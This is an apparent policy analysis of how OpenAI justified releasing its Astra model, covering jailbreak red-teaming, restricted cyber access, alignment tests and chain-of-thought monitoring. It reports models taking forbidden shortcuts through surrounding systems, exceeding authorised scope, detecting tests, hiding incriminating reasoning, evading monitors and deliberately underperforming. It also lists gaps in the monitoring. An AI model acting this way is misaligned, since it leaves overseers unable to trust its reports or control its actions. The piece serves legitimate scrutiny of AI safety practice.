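In the new monitoring system, classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the preceding events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within a further 30 minutes that the alert was false. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

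These time limits, among the few numbers in OpenAI's account of its safeguards, together allow about an hour between a warning sign and a pause. An hour is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to break an operating system, but long if the model already has a working attack. OpenAI therefore also relies on isolation. It designed its networks so that breaking into one program should not be enough to reach the internet.

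The closest thing to an outcome test is a new set of "blocking" alignment evaluations, which Astra models must pass before OpenAI's staff can use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI hasn't published what counts as failing.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related research projects were still on hold on August 18. OpenAI was evidently willing to delay its own research when a system lacked the required controls, which suggests that the company took its requirements seriously even though it could have written weaker ones.

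### Why OpenAI found Astra safe enough to release

OpenAI followed the procedure in version 2, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card includes a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report.

OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards against misuse must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems. This sounds stricter than its goal of adding friction to biological misuse. The scenarios it considered include software that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of power stations or other infrastructure, and a break-in costing billions of dollars at an international financial institution.

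These are the main results on misuse:

| What was tested | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of disguised cyber requests | Astra refuses 91.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% | Many of the attacks were built to beat older models, which exaggerates the improvement |
| Known jailbreaks, with safeguards on | None produced a working exploit on the benchmark | New attacks may differ from old ones |
| OpenAI's automated search for new jailbreaks | Found some that gave help with exploits | OpenAI added protections and was still testing them |
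| Attacks by four private red-teaming firms | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | The summary gives no hours of effort |
| Writing a demonstration exploit, with ordinary access | Astra completes 2.4% of tasks | Vetted users get far more |

A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough alone. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

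1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. OpenAI evidently understands the problem, because it runs another test in which the model passes only if it resists every one of a given number of attempts. The classifiers and bans should also make a real attack much harder than this calculation suggests.

The automated search is the most informative evidence for the adequacy test. OpenAI's red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and the rules its safeguards follow, which an outside attacker would not see. Part of the search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on one A100 chip. The red-teamers found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI released the model after adding protections against them. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, so it aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort".

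The private firms found no serious jailbreak, which counts in Astra's favour, particularly since they could see which layer had blocked them. But to count as a success, a jailbreak had to unlock help that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability survived. This is a sensible way to rank jailbreaks by danger, but it means the firms may have found weaker ones that don't appear in the result.

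#### Restricted access

Keeping the strongest cyber abilities away from most users probably supported OpenAI's case more than any jailbreak result did. With ordinary access, Astra completes 2.4% of the tasks that involve writing a demonstration exploit for a known type of flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers. At first, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

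Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of tasks in a test of arbitrary cyber requests, many of which defenders don't need. OpenAI checks the identity and organisation of the people it approves and requires them to secure their accounts, but it doesn't otherwise explain how it knows they are trustworthy. OpenAI's list of threats includes the theft of an account, which would be valuable to an attacker.

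Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI knew this before the release and accepted it, so "sufficiently" meant more than whatever level of protection customers wouldn't notice.

The Astra decision also suggests how OpenAI would handle the test case, in which a jailbreak yields usable answers to 7 of 10 weapons questions. Red-teamers would probably rate this jailbreak as serious. OpenAI would add a protection against it, check that the attack no longer worked, and consider a release. If it couldn't fix the jailbreak, it could restrict biology questions to vetted organisations. The framework still doesn't forbid OpenAI from releasing the model with the jailbreak unpatched and citing only its bans, but that would be surprising after Astra.

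### When the model can hide its reasoning

OpenAI relies first on alignment and then on monitoring to guard against the second danger, a model that attacks something without being asked. Alignment here means the model stays within its instructions and respects security restrictions even when breaking them would help it finish a task.

Astra did well in OpenAI's alignment tests. In one, based on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left a tempting shortcut through the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

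A weakness of these results is that a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. In a comparison using simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of detecting a test in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

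Monitoring is supposed to catch what alignment training misses. The monitor for released products reads the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring Astra's reasoning is less reliable than monitoring its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so.

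The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about Astra's abilities, although it had limited time and did not test whether the model could evade monitors. OpenAI's monitors did much better in several tests when they could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. However, they were poor at detecting a model that deliberately did badly on a test, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch this reliably.

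OpenAI gave three reasons why the finding didn't prevent a release. The evasion happened mostly when researchers told the model to evade. Astra seems less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that the model can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it may be able to conceal only fairly simple plans.

The argument is plausible, but the two layers of protection aren't independent. A model that can keep its thoughts out of its written reasoning can also hide that it has recognised a test. As Astra gets better at this, its good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of alignment, and monitoring becomes less effective. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem by calling for ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

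The monitoring has gaps too. It runs alongside the model's work rather than approving each step, so the model may do something harmful before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI can't automatically pause some API requests because they arrive separately and it can't link them into one conversation. It also doesn't use the monitor on an older interface where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

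Under Version 2, OpenAI can easily release a model when one safeguard gets weaker, because it needs only "one or more" arguments for each route to severe harm, and good alignment can be that argument. OpenAI had set itself a higher bar in *Path to Astra*, which says that safeguards "must" also be able to detect and contain dangerous misbehaviour quickly. A monitor that the model can sometimes evade may or may not meet that requirement, depending on how often it fails in real use, and nobody could have known the failure rate on the day of the release.

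### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI dropped its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The framework didn't clearly require OpenAI to hold the model back. It has no rule that a model must stay within its scope in testing, and OpenAI could have tried to argue that monitoring and restricted permissions would contain the problem. OpenAI would have had to hold the model back if its leadership found that the safeguards didn't sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The leadership may have found that, or it may have decided that customers shouldn't have an unreliable model.

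The decision follows from the argument OpenAI made for the first Astra, which relied mainly on the model respecting its limits and only secondarily on monitoring. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed a test of whether it respected its limits, so unless monitoring had improved, OpenAI had little case for releasing it.

A company with a vague standard can therefore still make a strict decision. But if OpenAI had written a rule in advance, outsiders would have known what to expect, and OpenAI would have to follow it the next time a model fails a similar test and the company is under more commercial pressure.

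### The missing rewrite

On August 18, OpenAI said it would change the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, in an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. It does not appear to have published the new version by early October 2026. OpenAI used the existing High and Critical levels when it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22. Its finding on Astra repeats the wording of version 2 almost exactly.

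OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses the company's legal duties and isn't the promised replacement. It does, in some cases, cover models used only inside the company, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

The Astra decision suggests several points that OpenAI could settle in a new framework. It could state the Critical standard in advance, including whether work must stop when OpenAI merely suspects that a model is Critical. It could define the limits on internal testing as clearly as those on release. It could also publish the pass mark for the blocking alignment evaluations it already uses to decide whether staff can use a model.

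In September 2026, OpenAI also proposed safety cases for training. This makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because an agent can do damage long before its release.

This kind of argument is harder to make than one for a release because the model changes during training, and a test from the first week may be a poor guide to the model in the fourth. Staff would have to predict what the model might learn to do, or repeat the tests at intervals and stop training if a result was worse than expected. OpenAI's August requirements could provide some of the evidence, such as whether the monitors are running and whether the model can reach the internet.

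A safety case for training could still be another judgement that the risk is acceptable. It would constrain OpenAI more if staff had to write down beforehand which test results would stop the run. OpenAI showed with GPT-6.1 Astra that it will act on a bad result, so such a commitment might be less of a burden than it fears.
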